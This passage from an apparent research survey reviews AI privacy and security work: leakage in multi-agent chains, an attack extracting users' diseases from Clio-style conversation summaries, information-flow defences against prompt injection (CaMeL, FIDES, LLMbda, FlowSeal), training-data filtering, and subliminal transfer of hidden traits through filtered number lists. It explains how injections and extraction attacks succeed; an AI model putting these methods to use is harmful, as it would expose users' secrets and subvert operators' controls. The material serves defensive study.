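The penalty made attacks fail much more often and lowered accuracy by six points. Results on financial questions were similar. The figure that rises from 0.49 to 1.05 is an average of how much each message reveals about its own agent's secret. Asif and Amiri treat this rise as support for their theorem, but the theorem uses those amounts to set an upper limit on what the final message reveals about all the secrets, which the table doesn't measure.

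The estimates also come from a neural network that the agents learn to defeat during training, so they may be too low, as with Elazar and Goldberg's adversary. The accuracy figures need checking too, because the five-agent chain without the penalty has a reported accuracy of 87% but an average log-loss of 1.88. If that loss covers the answer options, the two figures are hard to reconcile, since giving five options equal probability would score a lower loss of 1.61 nats.

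### Dividing up the job of keeping a secret

Adding agents can also reduce leakage if some of them act as filters. Li, Sun and colleagues tested this in *1-2-3 Check* using ConfAIde, a benchmark in which people at a meeting discuss a secret about someone who joins later. The system has to write a summary that leaves out the secret but includes the public information the latecomer missed.

In the three-agent version, an extractor lists what happened, a checker sorts the events into private and public, and an executor writes the summary. The checker either labels the private events or deletes them, and the executor may or may not also see the transcript. The table shows how often summaries leaked the secret or omitted public information:

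| Arrangement | GPT-4o leaks | GPT-4o omits | Llama 70B leaks | Llama 70B omits |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One agent | 23.0% | 12.0% | 29.5% | 23.5% |
| One agent, reasoning step by step | 2.0% | 32.5% | 3.0% | 27.5% |
| Three agents, labels, transcript | 5.0% | 20.0% | 24.0% | 23.5% |
| Three agents, labels, no transcript | 8.5% | 10.0% | 13.0% | 23.5% |
| Three agents, deletion, transcript | 15.0% | 9.0% | 3.0% | 19.5% |
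| Three agents, deletion, no transcript | 15.0% | 8.5% | 9.0% | 26.0% |

The best arrangement depended on the model. GPT-4o made the fewest errors of either kind with labels and no transcript, while Llama did best with deletion and the transcript. Many of the differences are within the margin of error, but the large fall in Llama's leakage is not.

Giving the executor less to read didn't reliably reduce leakage. With deletion, Llama leaked more often without the transcript than with it, possibly because the checker sometimes labels a private event as public and an executor without the transcript can't detect the error. A single agent that reasoned step by step leaked very little, so using three agents mostly helps preserve public information.

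Li and colleagues found a similar benefit on PrivacyLens, which tests actions such as sending an email. With GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, using three agents raised the share of actions that leaked no private information by 15 to 19 percentage points, with almost no loss of helpfulness. The reasoning model o3 avoided leaks more than 92% of the time but scored below 1.6 out of 3 for helpfulness.

These rates are for a single summary or action. If the same secret came up in 20 meetings and each summary had an independent 5% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be 64%.

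### Summarising users' conversations

Companies that run AI assistants want to know how people use them, partly to detect misuse, without having staff read private conversations. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, describe how Clio, Anthropic's system for this purpose, works:

1. A language model writes a short description of each conversation, with instructions to leave out identifying details.
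2. A program groups similar descriptions and drops small groups, for example those with fewer than 50 conversations.
3. Another model summarises a sample from each group.
4. A model grades each summary's privacy from 1 to 5, and Clio removes those that score 1 or 2.

Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, therefore relies on aggregation and the judgement of models. It has no mathematical guarantee.

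Annamalai and colleagues attacked their own copy of Clio. They hid invented medical conversations among 1,000 real ones, and the attacker tried to learn each target's disease. The attacker knew the target's age, gender and one symptom, had a list of possible diseases, and could add its own conversations. A guess from those facts alone was right 22% of the time, and no filter on the conversations could prevent that. When Clio used Claude models, its summaries raised the success rate to 34% if the attacker used simple word matching and 39% if it used a language model to read them. With Qwen models, the rates were 71% and 81%.

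A more cautious attacker guessed only when a disease appeared in a matching summary. Against the Claude version, it guessed for 17% of targets and was right every time. The layers of protection failed in different ways. The first model left the disease in 49% of its descriptions, and a minimum group size offers little protection if the attacker has written most of the group.

The final check, a grading model, was no more effective. In another test, an attacker who knew five symptoms extracted a disease from 163 summaries across four model families, and the grading model flagged none of them. It gave the top score to more than half of them, often because the medical details were generic and the summary contained no name or location. But an age, a gender and a few symptoms can together identify someone.

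With 100,000 conversations, the attack succeeded for only 2% of targets in the Claude version, but every answer it gave was still correct. Anthropic analyses far larger collections, so an outsider might need to insert very many conversations. According to Annamalai and colleagues, a third-party audit that Anthropic reported in August 2026 failed to identify any users. They object that the audit didn't cover outsiders who plant conversations and then read the published summaries. Their own test was also limited, because the targets were invented and the first Claude model in the pipeline was old.

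*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) does the same task with differential privacy. It adds noise when it groups conversations, measures the groups and counts keywords from a fixed list. A language model then writes each summary from the chosen keywords alone, so this step adds no privacy loss. Counting keywords in thousands of groups uses no more of the privacy budget than counting them in one, because each conversation belongs to only one group.

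In the strictest setting, Urania spends 2 on grouping, 1 on keyword counts, 1 on group sizes and 1 on choosing the keyword list, for a total of 5. The table shows how many topics from a simplified, non-private version of Clio also appeared in Urania's summaries:

| Total budget | Topics covered |
|---:|---:|
| No noise | 90.7% |
| 17 | 72.3% |
| 14 | 46.1% |
| 8 | 27.1% |
| 5 | 7.8% |

Even a budget of 5 lets one conversation change probabilities by a factor of 148, and at that level the number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300. The remaining summaries can also be vague or wrong. When one user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, the non-private system put the conversation under Russian language support, but Urania put it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". A language model preferred Urania's summaries 62% to 70% of the time, but Liu and colleagues suspect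 that people would be more likely to notice the lost detail.

Their own leakage test hardly separated the two systems. A detector tried to tell from the summaries whether one sensitive conversation was in the data. It scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the non-private version, where guessing scores 0.5. The attack by Annamalai and colleagues was much more revealing:

| System | Share of the attacker's confident answers that were right |
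|---|---:|
| Clio | 100% |
| Urania, budget 25 | 15% to 51% |
| Urania, budget 50 | 58% to 100% |

The ranges cover four model families. Noise sometimes puts an unrelated disease in a summary, so the attacker can no longer trust what it reads. But a budget of 25 allows a factor of about 70 billion, so the protection seen in this test is far stronger than what a budget of 25 guarantees, and it was observed against only one attack. Kairouz co-wrote both papers, so an independent comparison would be useful.

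Google has since applied Urania to requests for its image generator, according to *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (2026). Differential privacy works well for questions about common uses, because one conversation barely changes the answer. But safety researchers may be looking for a dangerous use that appears in only a few conversations. With a strict privacy budget, Urania has to hide nearly all evidence of such a use. A system like Clio could report it if the group of conversations were large enough, but at greater risk to the people in that group.

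## Can a filter stop untrusted text from steering an agent?

In a prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions into an email, web page or other text that an AI system will read. The attack succeeds if a model follows those instructions as if they came from its user.

A defence has to limit the influence of untrusted text, and even a very short message can have a lot of influence. Suppose a stranger's email asks an assistant to forward ten invoices, but the reader model can send the planner only one of four words: keep, move, decline or delete. Each call passes at most two bits, which leaves no room for a request about invoices. But a stranger who controls the reader model's choice can still get a meeting deleted. If the only options were "keep" and "delete", one bit would be enough. Four harmless options would pass just as many bits as the original four and do no damage.

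Many defences train models to ignore injected instructions, or scan text for anything suspicious. These can make attacks succeed less often, but they don't guarantee that the next one will fail. *Information-flow control* labels data and restricts where that data, and anything it influenced, may go. The label depends on where the text came from, so an attacker can't remove it by rewording the text.

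### Labels, and exceptions to them

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply a scheme that Dorothy Denning published in 1976. Denning arranged labels in a *lattice*, which has an order that determines where data may flow and a rule for combining labels, written ⊔. For integrity, the simplest lattice has two labels, trusted and untrusted. Anything that combines the two is untrusted:

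trusted ⊔ untrusted = untrusted.

For confidentiality, combining public and secret data gives secret data in the same way. A label can also list the people who may read something. If the user and Ann may read one email, and the user and Ben may read another, only the user may read a summary of both:

{user, Ann} ⊔ {user, Ben} = {user}.

An integrity label can list everyone who might have written part of a text. These lists grow when texts are combined. For example, the label on a summary of Ann's and Ben's texts lists both of them, because both could have influenced the summary.

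The strictest goal is *noninterference*, which Costa and colleagues credit to Goguen and Meseguer (1982). For an agent that acts with some randomness, it means that untrusted input cannot change the probability of any action:

p(a | t, u) = p(a | t, u′),

where a is an action, t is the trusted input, and u and u′ are any two untrusted inputs. The simulatable auditor met a condition of this kind, because its refusals didn't depend on the hidden records. To protect a secret, u and u′ become two possible secrets and a becomes whatever an outsider can see.

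An email assistant that met this condition for all incoming mail could never move a meeting at a colleague's request. Useful systems therefore need exceptions. *Declassification* lets chosen secret information, such as the user's free hours, become public. *Endorsement* lets the system treat chosen untrusted information, such as the weekday a colleague requests, as trusted.

Systems also differ in which flows they track. In an *explicit flow*, data passes into a result, as when the planner copies a sentence from an email into a reply. In an *implicit flow*, data determines which step runs. If the planner sends the team a standard notice only when an email mentions an operation, the team can infer the operation from the notice, even though it contains no text from the email. Untrusted text can also steer the planner through an implicit flow, as when a stranger's email causes it to cancel a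 meeting, even though the cancellation quotes nothing from the email.

### CaMeL: writing the plan before reading the email

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) says CaMeL builds on Simon Willison's *dual-LLM pattern*. In this pattern, a privileged model makes the plan and never reads untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads untrusted text but cannot call tools.

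Suppose the user asks the assistant to move Tuesday's meeting if anyone has requested it. A system of this design would work as follows:

1. The privileged model reads the user's request and writes a short program. The program fetches the emails, looks for a requested day and moves the meeting if it finds one.
2. An interpreter runs the program and labels each value according to its source.
3. When the program needs to understand an email, the quarantined model reads it and returns a value, such as "Friday".
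4. Before a sensitive tool call, the interpreter checks the labels on the values involved and on the conditions that led to the call. It blocks the call if the policy forbids it.

The stranger's email cannot make this program send invoices, because the program has no step that sends them. The email could still make the quarantined model return the wrong day. The design therefore protects the choice of steps more than the values that pass through them.

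AgentDojo is a benchmark that tests agents on simulated office, travel, banking and workplace-messaging tasks, with and without injected instructions. Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each. CaMeL completed 32 of 48 runs with GPT-5.2 and 34 with MiMo-v2.5 when its policy checks were off. Turning the checks on reduced this to 18 with each model.

Separating the plan from the data stopped most attacks by itself. Among attacked runs that finished, 5 attacks succeeded in 622 runs with the checks off, and none succeeded in 588 with them on. In this test, the checks prevented attacks that worked less than 1% of the time, but they also stopped the system from completing nearly half of the tasks it completed without them. The test was easy for any system that plans first, because in 97 of its 144 pairings of a task with an attack, the attacker needed a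 step that a plan for the task would normally never include.

Separating the plan from the data gives little protection if the plan lets the data determine which tools are used. Two of the five successes came from a task in which the user told the agent to follow the instructions in a file. The privileged model wrote a program with a branch for every tool, so whoever wrote the file could choose which tools the agent used.

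Garby and colleagues also found gaps in how CaMeL tracks secrets. When a secret decides whether a program changes a value, CaMeL labels the value as secret only if the change happens. But an unchanged value reveals something about the secret too, just as an unredacted record can. The code that retries a failed plan is outside the part of the system that tracks labels. A blocked attempt can reveal something about the secret that caused the block, as a refusal can, and the tracking doesn't limit how much an attacker learns from repeated attempts. CaMeL has no proof that rules out such gaps, and its designers call formalising it a "crucial direction" for further work.

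### FIDES: hiding the email from the planner

Costa and colleagues built FIDES for a planner that chooses its next step after each result. An ordinary planner adds everything it reads to its context, so a single untrusted email makes the whole context untrusted. FIDES keeps untrusted content out of the context for as long as it can. For the same request about Tuesday's meeting, it would work as follows:

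1. The planner reads the user's request and calls the email tool.
2. The software finds that the body of an email is untrusted. It stores the body in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name.
3. The planner asks a quarantined model whether the hidden email requests a new day, and allows only "yes" or "no" as an answer.
4. The planner reads the answer. The label on its context now shows that the context contains untrusted information, but only a yes or no.
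5. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the new day into another variable. The planner calls the calendar tool with that variable and never sees the day itself.
6. Ordinary program code checks the labels against a policy before the call goes ahead.

One policy allows a consequential action only if it comes from trusted data. Another allows a message only if all its recipients may read everything that went into it. Engineers can relax the first policy for parts of a call, for example by requiring a trusted recipient but allowing untrusted text in the message body. They can also accept a yes or no from an untrusted source, on the grounds that one bit is unlikely to carry an injection, but whether that is safe depends on what a "yes" triggers.

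For secrets, Costa and colleagues prove a property called *explicit secrecy*. It prevents secret data from flowing directly into places an outsider can see, but it doesn't cover what the outsider can infer from the order of tool calls, timing, or packet length. They chose this weaker property because, they argue, full noninterference would in effect forbid any tool call with public effects once the agent had read something secret.

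FIDES cannot guarantee that the quarantined model answers correctly. For example, when a user asks for a summary of three emails, one of them may contain instructions to make the summary empty. The planner would still send the summary to the right person, but the summary would be empty.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on all four AgentDojo environments with GPT-4o. An ordinary agent without checks fell for 152 injections, and FIDES without checks fell for 21. With policy checks on, neither fell for any. The checks therefore provided the security, and the hidden variables helped the agent complete more tasks despite them:

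| Tasks completed, no attack | Office | Travel | Banking | Messaging |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent, checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Averaged over the four environments, the ordinary agent's score fell from 84% to 42% with checks, while FIDES with checks scored 50%. Some of the loss was intended, because many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and the policy blocks most banking actions once the planner has read an untrusted file. Other failures came from GPT-4o, which confused variables or made unnecessary calls. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 used the variables better and raised FIDES's score on the travel tasks from 41% to 68%. Both models are now old, so a current one might lose less.

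The count of zero injections also needs qualification. Costa and colleagues labelled a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, but engineers of a real system don't have a list of future attacks. AgentDojo's scoring counted three successful attacks against FIDES with checks, which Costa and colleagues inspected and discounted. The kinds of success they discounted include actions the policy permits and injections that change only the wording of a text. The version they tested left out the restricted yes-or-no answers, so the results don't show how safe that exception is.

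### When everything becomes untrusted

Labels tend to spread. If the planner reads forty emails and one is untrusted, the strict rule makes everything it writes afterwards untrusted. Lists of permitted readers shrink in a similar way. If each email came from a different colleague and only that colleague and the user may read it, then only the user may read what the planner writes after reading all forty, so the planner couldn't reply to a colleague about that colleague's own email. The rule has to be this cautious because nobody can see which parts of its context a model used.

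Hiding untrusted text in variables delays its spread. Reading each email in a separate conversation can also contain it, because the model cannot mix that email with the others. But both methods make it harder for the planner to connect facts from several emails, and extra calls to a quarantined model take time and tokens.

Other proposals estimate which inputs influenced a model's answer. According to Costa and colleagues, a method by Siddiqui and colleagues (2024) tries to find these messages and then generates the answer again from them alone, so the new answer needs only their labels. The omitted messages may still have a little influence, because the choice of which messages to keep depends on them too. RTBAS, by Zhong and colleagues (2025), makes similar estimates from the model's attention (the weights it gives to different parts of its input) or from a second model's judgement. A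 wrong estimate can remove a label that should have stayed.

A system could also mark a document as trusted after a classifier finds no injection in it. That would allow more tasks, but the protection would then depend on the classifier, which is the kind of probabilistic defence that labels were supposed to improve on.

Some tasks remain impossible under any strict policy. Garby and colleagues report results for TypeGuard, a defence by Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova that also uses information-flow control. On 21 AgentDojo messaging tasks, TypeGuard completed 15 without policies and 8 with them, while CaMeL with policies completed 7. TypeGuard's developers conclude that many of the tasks "involve flows that no secure policy would admit" and suggest asking the user to confirm them. Costa and colleagues warn that people who must confirm too many actions tire of checking them.

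### A guarantee for every program

Garby, Gordon and Sands designed a small programming language for agents, called LLMbda, so that one theorem could cover every program written in it, including programs that a language model writes while the agent is running. Every value in LLMbda has a label, and so does the conversation with the model. Another label records which data determined that the program reached its current step, so LLMbda also tracks implicit flows. If a secret determines whether the program adds a message to a public conversation, the program stops.

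Language models respond with some randomness, so the theorem concerns probabilities. Take two runs of a program whose inputs differ only in a secret. Let μ(q) and ν(q) be the probabilities that an outsider sees the result q. Some runs produce no result, because they never end or because a check stops them. Call the probabilities of this d_μ and d_ν. Then

½ Σ |μ(q) − ν(q)| ≤ (d_μ + d_ν)/2.

The secret can affect what the outsider sees only to the extent that runs fail to finish. If both runs always finish, the right side is zero, and what the outsider sees has the same probabilities whatever the secret is. If 2% of runs fail to finish with one secret and 4% with the other, the left side is at most 0.03.

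The proof imagines a simplified version of the program that skips every computation depending on the secret and puts in a dummy value. Its results have the same probabilities, ω(q), for both secrets. It also produces each visible result at least as often as the real program does, because skipping a computation can only remove reasons to stop. So μ and ν are never above ω, and

|μ(q) − ν(q)| ≤ [ω(q) − μ(q)] + [ω(q) − ν(q)].

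The probabilities ω(q) sum to at most 1, so over all results the first bracket sums to at most d_μ and the second to at most d_ν. Halving the total gives the bound.

The theorem also applies to integrity, with untrusted text in place of the secret and trusted results in place of what the outsider sees. It makes no assumption about how well the language model resists attacks. Garby and colleagues checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, and their agents run on the same interpreter that the proof covers. But someone still has to label the data sources correctly and put checks on the sensitive tools. The bound covers only a single run, so small leaks could add up if an outsider can start the program many times.

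LLMbda makes exceptions through an explicit endorsement command. For example, a program can have a quarantined model sort an email into one of a few fixed categories and then endorse the category. With n categories, the sender can influence the choice by at most log₂ n bits. Garby and colleagues prove that endorsing untrusted data never weakens the protection of secrets, but endorsement does remove the protection against untrusted influence for the endorsed value.

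Garby and colleagues mainly criticize FIDES for not tracking secrets through control flow. Its confidentiality policy checks what a message contains, but the decision to send a harmless message can also depend on a secret. They add that this omission matters most in systems where programs can easily turn data into choices about what to run, such as agents that write code. They also object to the exception for small values such as yes or no, because someone who examines a run afterwards can't tell an intended exception from a leak.

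Costa and colleagues had already acknowledged the gap in control flow and defended it as necessary to keep the agent usable. The results for LLMbda partly support them, since an agent that tracked every flow also needed exceptions to complete some tasks. Randori, an agent that Garby and colleagues wrote in LLMbda, first practises its plan in an artificial world where all data is trusted, then runs the finished plan on real data. The plan may contain endorsements, but the model writes them before it sees any untrusted data.

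Randori, with its checks always on, completed 36 of 48 runs on the AgentDojo banking tasks with GPT-5.2 and 31 with MiMo-v2.5, compared with CaMeL's 18. Without endorsement, the MiMo version completed 26. These differences are uncertain because there were only 16 different tasks. The experiment also covered only one of AgentDojo's four environments.

Attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs. In both, the user had asked Randori to make the payment described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Without endorsement, Randori would have blocked the payment, but it would also have blocked payment of an honest bill, because a label that marks a file as untrusted doesn't show whether the bill in it is genuine. CaMeL's designers encountered the same case and placed it outside the threats CaMeL is meant to stop.

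### Influence without matching words

An auditor can't reliably tell whether a stranger's email affected the planner by searching the planner's messages for the email's words. The search fails if the planner paraphrases the email, and it fails completely if the email only changes which tool the planner uses. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, which looks for both kinds of influence in the log of a finished run.

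NeuroTaint first traces which sources could have reached a sensitive action, including through notes the agent saved in an earlier session. It then checks each source against the action's contents for a planted marker, shared strings of text and similar meaning. If none of these matches, it replaces the source with neutral text and has a language model predict whether the agent would still have taken the same action. A prediction that it would not counts as evidence of influence, but it is weaker evidence than rerunning the agent many times with and without the source.

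Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on TaintBench, a set of 400 scenarios they wrote for 20 agent frameworks. Untrusted data influences a sensitive action in half of them. NeuroTaint found 187 of these 200 cases and raised 16 false alarms. A detector based on FIDES found 108 and raised 106 false alarms. Of the 40 cases where the untrusted data affected only the agent's decision, NeuroTaint found 37 and the FIDES detector found 17. Most of the cases NeuroTaint missed were ones where repeated paraphrasing had left little of the original text to match.

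These scores are weak evidence of how well FIDES blocks attacks. In FIDES as Costa and colleagues describe it, once the planner has read an untrusted email, everything it writes is untrusted, including its choice of tool. FIDES would therefore stop a consequential action that the email had redirected, without proving that the email was the cause. TaintBench would count the same caution as a false alarm whenever the email had no effect. The detector also flagged nothing in four of the 20 frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses. This may reflect how Cai and colleagues connected it to those frameworks. On InjecAgent and ToolEmu, two older benchmarks that score unsafe actions, the two systems did almost equally well.

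The main test ran the agents on GPT-4.1-mini. When the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6, NeuroTaint found only 55% of the scenarios marked as positive. Cai and colleagues suggest that stronger models often refuse before they reach the sensitive action, which would leave less influence to find. NeuroTaint also works only after the agent has acted, so it can show an engineer which email probably caused a cancellation but can't prevent it.

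### Where to put the check

A person can also get secrets out of an agent with ordinary requests that contain no injected commands. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, argue that a model shouldn't rely on a conversation that the other person controls to decide whether a disclosure is acceptable. Someone who makes a disclosure look like routine work may keep the model from applying its privacy rules at all.

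One defence instructs a model to verify who is asking, request consent from the person concerned and wait for the answer. Earlier attacks obtained 1.9% to 3.0% of the protected items. New attacks obtained 44% to 76% by presenting the request as shared work, relying on what the agent left unchanged in a document, or splitting the request across two channels. The instructions began with "when a request for information is received", so they had no effect if the model didn't recognise that it was being asked for information.

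Shim and colleagues propose a defence, FlowSeal, that puts the check in program code between the agent and its tools. The code labels private records by owner and tracks which ones the agent has read. Before any message or edit reaches an outsider who lacks permission to see those records, the code sends the proposed text and the relevant records to a separate language model. That model receives none of the conversation and outputs only "safe" or "blocked". If it blocks the text, the agent can ask the owner for permission.

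Shim and colleagues prove that no content derived from a protected record reaches such an outsider unless this separate model makes a mistake. The agent cannot skip the check, but the hardest part, deciding whether a text reveals a record, is still left to a language model. In their experiments, between 0% and 3.3% of protected items leaked under FlowSeal. Another language model judged what had leaked, so these figures also depend on that model's accuracy. FlowSeal completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best of the other defences. In a smaller test with real Gmail and Notion accounts, leakage through unchanged entries was 34.7% under an earlier defence and zero under FlowSeal.

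Costa and colleagues describe FIDES as using ordinary code to check the labels before each tool call, which conflicts with Shim and colleagues' statement that it leaves all policy enforcement to the language model. FlowSeal and FIDES do differ in how they make exceptions. FlowSeal uses a model to judge whether a particular text reveals a record, while FIDES relies on labels and on limits such as allowing only a yes-or-no answer. Shim and colleagues didn't include FIDES in their experiments, so there is no direct comparison.

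FlowSeal isn't designed to stop prompt injection. Shim and colleagues leave that to other tools and better models, citing OpenAI's report that GPT-5.6 Sol had one sixth as many prompt-injection failures as a model from four months earlier. An assistant that reads strangers' emails and also holds colleagues' secrets would need protection against both prompt injection and attempts to extract those secrets.

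## Does filtering training data limit what a model can infer?

Filters on an agent's messages don't remove what its model learned in training. Developers can act earlier and filter the documents from which the model learns. Let X be all the documents available, M the ones the developer selects, and W the weights of the finished model. If Y is a fact that the developer wants to keep out, and the model learns only from M, then

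Y → X → M → W

is a Markov chain, and I(Y;W) ≤ I(Y;M). If the training set carries no information about Y, no prompt can extract Y from the model except by luck. A developer can also train a finished model to refuse questions about Y, or to "unlearn" it, but the weights already contain the information by then, and some of it may survive.

### Removing documents or single words

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, filtering the data to keep out knowledge related to biological weapons. They used a public set of biology questions as a harmless stand-in for that knowledge. Their strongest filter dropped every document with at least two blocklisted terms, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in a shorter final phase.

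A model could score 46% on the original test by always choosing the longest of the four answers, so O'Brien and colleagues also had the models rate each answer without seeing the others. On this version, the filtered models scored no better than chance, and they showed no loss in unrelated skills.

The filtered models resisted relearning the missing knowledge through up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out. Earlier protections failed after less than a tenth as much training. One of them, circuit breaking, disrupts a trained model's processing of harmful text. Training on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but did not change the filtered models' scores, which suggests that circuit breaking had only suppressed the knowledge.

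Supplying the facts in the prompt was much more effective. The filtered models did well when a question came with a passage that contained the answer. The filter had removed facts but not the ability to understand them. Adding circuit breaking blocked this method, but no combination of defences resisted an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the passage.

Dropping whole documents also discards the harmless text in them. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve the model's knowledge of biology. They used a small classifier to find medical tokens in educational web pages, then replaced each one with a placeholder. In a milder version, the model could still read the medical tokens but was not trained to predict them.

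Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, and filtering affected the larger ones more. After token removal, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. After document filtering, it matched one trained with about one thirtieth. The filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams. Token filtering slightly lowered biology scores and had no noticeable effect on other subjects.

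An attacker could still reteach the largest model medicine, but needed about 13 times as much text after token removal as after a leading unlearning method. The filtered model also learned to refuse medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing ordinary requests more often. Rathi and Radford suggest this was because it only had to tell familiar material from unfamiliar. It had more trouble telling neurology from infectious disease, so developers couldn't easily set different rules for the two.

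These models are far smaller than today's leading systems, and the evidence concerns factual knowledge. Filtering seems less reliable against unwanted behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues point to two studies in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate. They suggest that precise facts come from a small share of documents, while a tendency such as using toxic language doesn't depend on precise knowledge.

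### Facts that the remaining text implies

Deleting every statement of a fact makes I(Y;M) zero only if the remaining text is independent of the fact. Suppose a company deletes every document that names the site of its new office. Three delivery records remain in separate documents, and each gives the site's distance from a different town:

| Town | Position of the town | Distance to the site |
|---|---|---:|
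| A | Starting point | 5 km |
| B | 8 km east of A | 5 km |
| C | 6 km north of A | 5 km |

The first record narrows the site's location to a circle. Adding the second leaves two possible points, and adding the third leaves only the one 4 km east and 3 km north of A. A filter that checks each document separately would keep all three records. To locate the site, the model also needs the towns' positions, which it could learn from any map.

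*Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein and colleagues, 2024) reported that language models can infer hidden structure from scattered training data and describe it. Models have improved greatly since then, so current models may infer more.

Models can also learn from small fragments. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up basic French from short quotations in English documents. They add that some data improves a skill without containing the relevant knowledge, so a classifier that looks for the knowledge will miss that data. The near-chance scores suggest that the filtered models reconstructed little of the removed material, but they don't establish how much a larger model would reconstruct.

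### A preference hidden in numbers

*Subliminal learning* is a more surprising failure of filtering, in which a model acquires a trait from data with no visible connection to it. Cloud and colleagues first demonstrated it in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the standard experiment:

1. A system prompt (standing instructions at the start of a conversation) tells a teacher model that it loves a certain animal, such as wolves. The teacher then continues lists of three-digit numbers.
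2. A program discards every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. A student model, which starts as a copy of the teacher without the instruction about wolves, trains on 10,000 of the remaining answers.
4. The researchers ask the student about its favourite animal.

Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training and in up to 50.4% afterwards. The increase depended on the size of the LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that researchers train while leaving the original weights fixed. The preference for wolves transferred weakly or not at all when the adapter was too small or too large.

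How often a student mentioned wolves also depended on the system prompt. The student that reached 50.4% had trained and answered under Qwen's default prompt. Without a system prompt, it mentioned wolves only 12.9% of the time. In another run, where training and testing both used a prompt that named ChatGPT, the figure was 97.9%. An evaluator who tries only one system prompt could therefore miss the trait.

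### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about teachers and students that start from the same weights. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, analyse the simplest case, in which each model takes one small training step. The core of the argument is short. Let L be a loss that falls as the trait gets stronger, with gradient ∇L at the shared weights. The teacher learns the trait by changing its weights by

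Δ = −η∇L,

where η is the size of its step. Now give both models some unrelated input. Their outputs differ by about JΔ, where J is a matrix that records how much each output changes when each weight changes. If the student takes a step of size ε to reduce half the squared difference, its weights change by

δ = εJᵀJΔ.

The student's loss on the trait then changes by about

∇L · δ = −(ε/η) |JΔ|² ≤ 0.

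The student either moves toward the trait or doesn't move, regardless of what the input is about. Filtering by subject matter prevents this movement only if the teacher's change has no effect on the remaining outputs, so that JΔ = 0.

The shared starting weights matter because the teacher's and student's outputs then differ only by what the teacher learned, and the same matrix J converts that difference back into a change of weights. If the student starts from different weights, much of the difference is unrelated to the trait and a given weight may have a different function in each model, so the student's step could point in any direction.

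*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes the original theorem as a local result that covers the student's first step but not a long training run. Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested longer training in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, using small networks that recognise handwritten digits. Each network had ten outputs for the digits and three extra ones with no assigned meaning. The teacher trained on real digits using only the ten digit outputs. The student trained only on random noise and learned to copy the teacher's three extra outputs.

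The student nevertheless recognised 55% of real digits on average, compared with about 10% by guessing. Its training steps pointed slightly toward better digit recognition 78% of the time. When Kitkana and Arora removed that part of each step, accuracy fell to 10%, although the student copied the extra outputs just as well. This small but persistent push therefore caused the learning, at least in this network. Kitkana and Arora needed real digits to work out which part of each step to remove, and a developer who doesn't know which trait to look for wouldn't know what data to use.

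### How far subliminal learning reaches

Researchers disagree about what subliminal learning requires. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights instead of an adapter. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports the same result for three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and reports no effect with plain gradient descent, a simpler training method than the usual one. But Tang, Anand and Paulo produced the effect in a model with 160 million parameters by training all its weights with plain gradient descent (*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, 2026). Adapters and more elaborate training methods can therefore help, but they aren't always necessary.

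Tang and colleagues also found that shared starting weights aren't necessary. They compared students of animal-loving teachers with control students that had trained on an unbiased model's numbers. The table shows how many students named the animal with a higher probability than every control did, and the median gain among those students:

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain, percentage points |
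|---|---:|---:|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia, different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different starting weights and training data | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer between different models was usually weak, but the largest gain between Pythia models with different starting weights and data order was 61 points. Many of the strongest results came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability, so they may exaggerate the effect in normal use. Still, choosing a teacher from another model family only reduces the risk.

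Developers often train a student model on a teacher model's probabilities for each next token, which carry more information than the text alone. Tang and colleagues had students write their own text, screened it for references to the teacher's preferred animal, and used the teacher's probabilities to correct the students. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. The screen removed references to bears from the text, but the teacher's probabilities for animal words still reached the student. In a version that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens, ignoring 43 animal-name tokens greatly reduced the transfer between copies of the same model but didn't eliminate it.

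### Putting the hidden trait into words

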